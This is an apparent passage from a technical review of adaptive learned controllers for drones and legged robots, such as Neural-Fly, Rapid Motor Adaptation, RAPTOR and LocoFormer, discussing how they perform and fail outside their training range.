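| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

L1 adaptive control and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion) estimate the aerodynamic force from recent measurements, without learned features. Neural-Fly with a constant feature works in much the same way, using Neural-Fly's update rule.

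Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, but its lead shrank outside the training range. Its error was 35% lower than INDI's on average, but the gap fell from 54% in still air to 14% at 12.1 m/s, twice the fastest training wind. The learned features still helped at that speed, reducing the error by 22% compared with the constant feature, down from 42% in still air. But much of the success there came from feedback, since INDI came close with no training data.

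The controllers without learned features lag slightly behind the force because they must measure a change before responding to it. Neural-Fly can predict how the force changes as the drone turns. But in the strongest winds and in varying winds, its predicted force visibly differed from the measured force, which O'Connell and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned model.

The other drone was an Intel Aero, which weighs 1.4 kg and is 52 cm wide. The test drone is 85 cm wide and has tilted rotors. Mean errors were 8 to 19% higher with the Intel Aero's features than with the test drone's own. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that the features do not depend on the vehicle, which is a little too strong. They also tested the transfer in only one direction. Outdoors, where the drone relied on GPS, the mean error was 7.5 cm in winds of up to 4.9 m/s, which is inside the training range.

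### Why the errors stay manageable

Because the model is linear in the context, the same features could work in any wind. A formula updates the context, so there is no trained encoder that could fail in an unfamiliar wind. But the features also depend on the drone's state, and the drone leans more steeply in stronger wind than it did in training, so the network still has to extrapolate over its inputs. O'Connell and colleagues prove that features and coefficients of this form can approximate any sufficiently smooth force arbitrarily closely, but only over a fixed range of winds and states. The proof does not show that features fitted in the lower half of that range will work in the upper half.

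Feedback limits how far the model's remaining errors push the drone off its path. Suppose the air pushes with 10 newtons, the model predicts 9, and the controller pushes back with 20 newtons for every metre of position error. The 1-newton prediction error moves the drone 5 cm off its path. Without the model, the same feedback would leave it 50 cm off.

Tracking is also easier than long-range forecasting. The model only has to estimate the current force, and a new measurement corrects the estimate a fiftieth of a second later, so errors do not build up as they do in closed-loop prediction.

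### Where it should fail

The drone's maximum thrust is 2.2 times its weight, and that thrust must also hold the drone up. It therefore cannot hold its position against a horizontal force of more than √(2.2² − 1) ≈ 1.96 times its weight, however accurate its coefficients are. Tracking should fail earlier, because turning and accelerating also need thrust. If drag grows with the square of the wind speed, doubling the wind speed quadruples the force. O'Connell and colleagues say that control near these limits needs further research.

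Forces outside the span of the features should cause a more gradual failure. For example, a load swinging on a cable pulls in a direction that depends on the load's position, which is not among the network's inputs. The same drone state can then occur with opposite forces, so the coefficients have to keep changing as the load swings.

*Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the narrow inputs and the leftover error. Its network reads a short window of past states, and its controller moves the estimated force towards the measured one at a rate L. The remaining error then depends on how fast the part of the force that the model misses changes, and no longer on its size. If the model misses a constant 2 newtons, the correction removes all of it. If the missed part changes by 2 newtons per second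 and L is 10 per second, an error of about 0.2 newtons remains.

In simulation, the correction reduced the position error from 15.8 to 8.3 cm. It also helped when a real drone carried a swinging load, and when one carried a load through turbulent wind. Refitting the coefficients directly by least squares gave the best force estimates, but the real drone began to oscillate because its inner controller could not keep up with such fast feedback.

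### Legged robots that infer a latent context

Walking robots usually get their context from a trained network. In Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), a simulated four-legged robot first learns to walk with access to 17 numbers, such as payload and friction, which an encoder compresses into a context vector of eight numbers. A second network then learns to infer this vector from the last half-second of movement, as the context encoders of simulated agents do. On the real robot, only the second network supplies the vector, which it updates ten times a second.

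Training payloads were at most 6 kg, yet the real 12 kg robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. It also walked down outdoor stairs in 70% of attempts, though it had never trained on stairs. But nothing in the design makes the policy linear in its context or bounds the error. Kumar and colleagues say that the training range should cover what the robot will meet.

### What tests since 2025 have found

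One response is to widen the training range. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a single network of 2,084 weights on 1,000 simulated drones, and it flew ten real ones weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg. It also stabilised a drone that had a mixture of two- and three-blade propellers, although every training drone had four identical ones. In a simulated test at a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12, when the training maximum was 5, the drone stayed under control but with a substantial height error. Capping the ratio at 5 restored excellent tracking. *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a smaller extrapolation, on a real 39 g drone whose thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.9 was outside the training range. Gusts of up to 2.5 m/s added only 1.6 cm to its average error.

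In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, with a context covering many seconds of movement, including earlier falls. When they locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, it learned to walk on three legs within two to three seconds, although no training robot had three legs. With its lower legs cut off, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began to walk. These demonstrations have no success rates, so they show that such adaptation can happen but not how often it does.

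In *MAVEN* (2026), a non-adaptive drone policy was trained on thrust losses of up to 50% in one rotor. It succeeded more than 96% of the time at losses of up to 45%, but only 31% of the time at 60%, where the adaptive policy could still fly the course. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) found that adaptation helped a real four-legged robot with restricted joints or a 5 kg load, though the robot occasionally failed in the most extreme settings. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) lists context values outside the training range as a case its method does not handle.

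When inference is not enough, the remaining option is to retrain the model on new data. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026), a real drone used inference alone to recover in about one second from a wind direction that its model already represented. After the researchers cut a propeller, the model had to learn the new behaviour from further flights.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much retraining helped a 19 kg two-legged robot whose policy had trained with payloads of up to 3 kg. Before retraining, the robot failed all five trials carrying 15 kg and all five on oiled ground. They then collected about 30 minutes of real movement in each condition, updated a learned model of the robot's dynamics and retrained the policy inside that model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all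 five on oil.

In simulation, they also compared other remedies. A version of Rapid Motor Adaptation that had trained with payloads of up to 20 kg succeeded only 70% of the time with 15 kg, even though that load was within its training range. Another method estimated the payload and friction from the recorded data and trained a policy for those values. It succeeded 96% of the time with the load but never on the slippery floor, because it had inferred a friction coefficient of 0.89 instead of 0.25 and trained the policy for the wrong floor.
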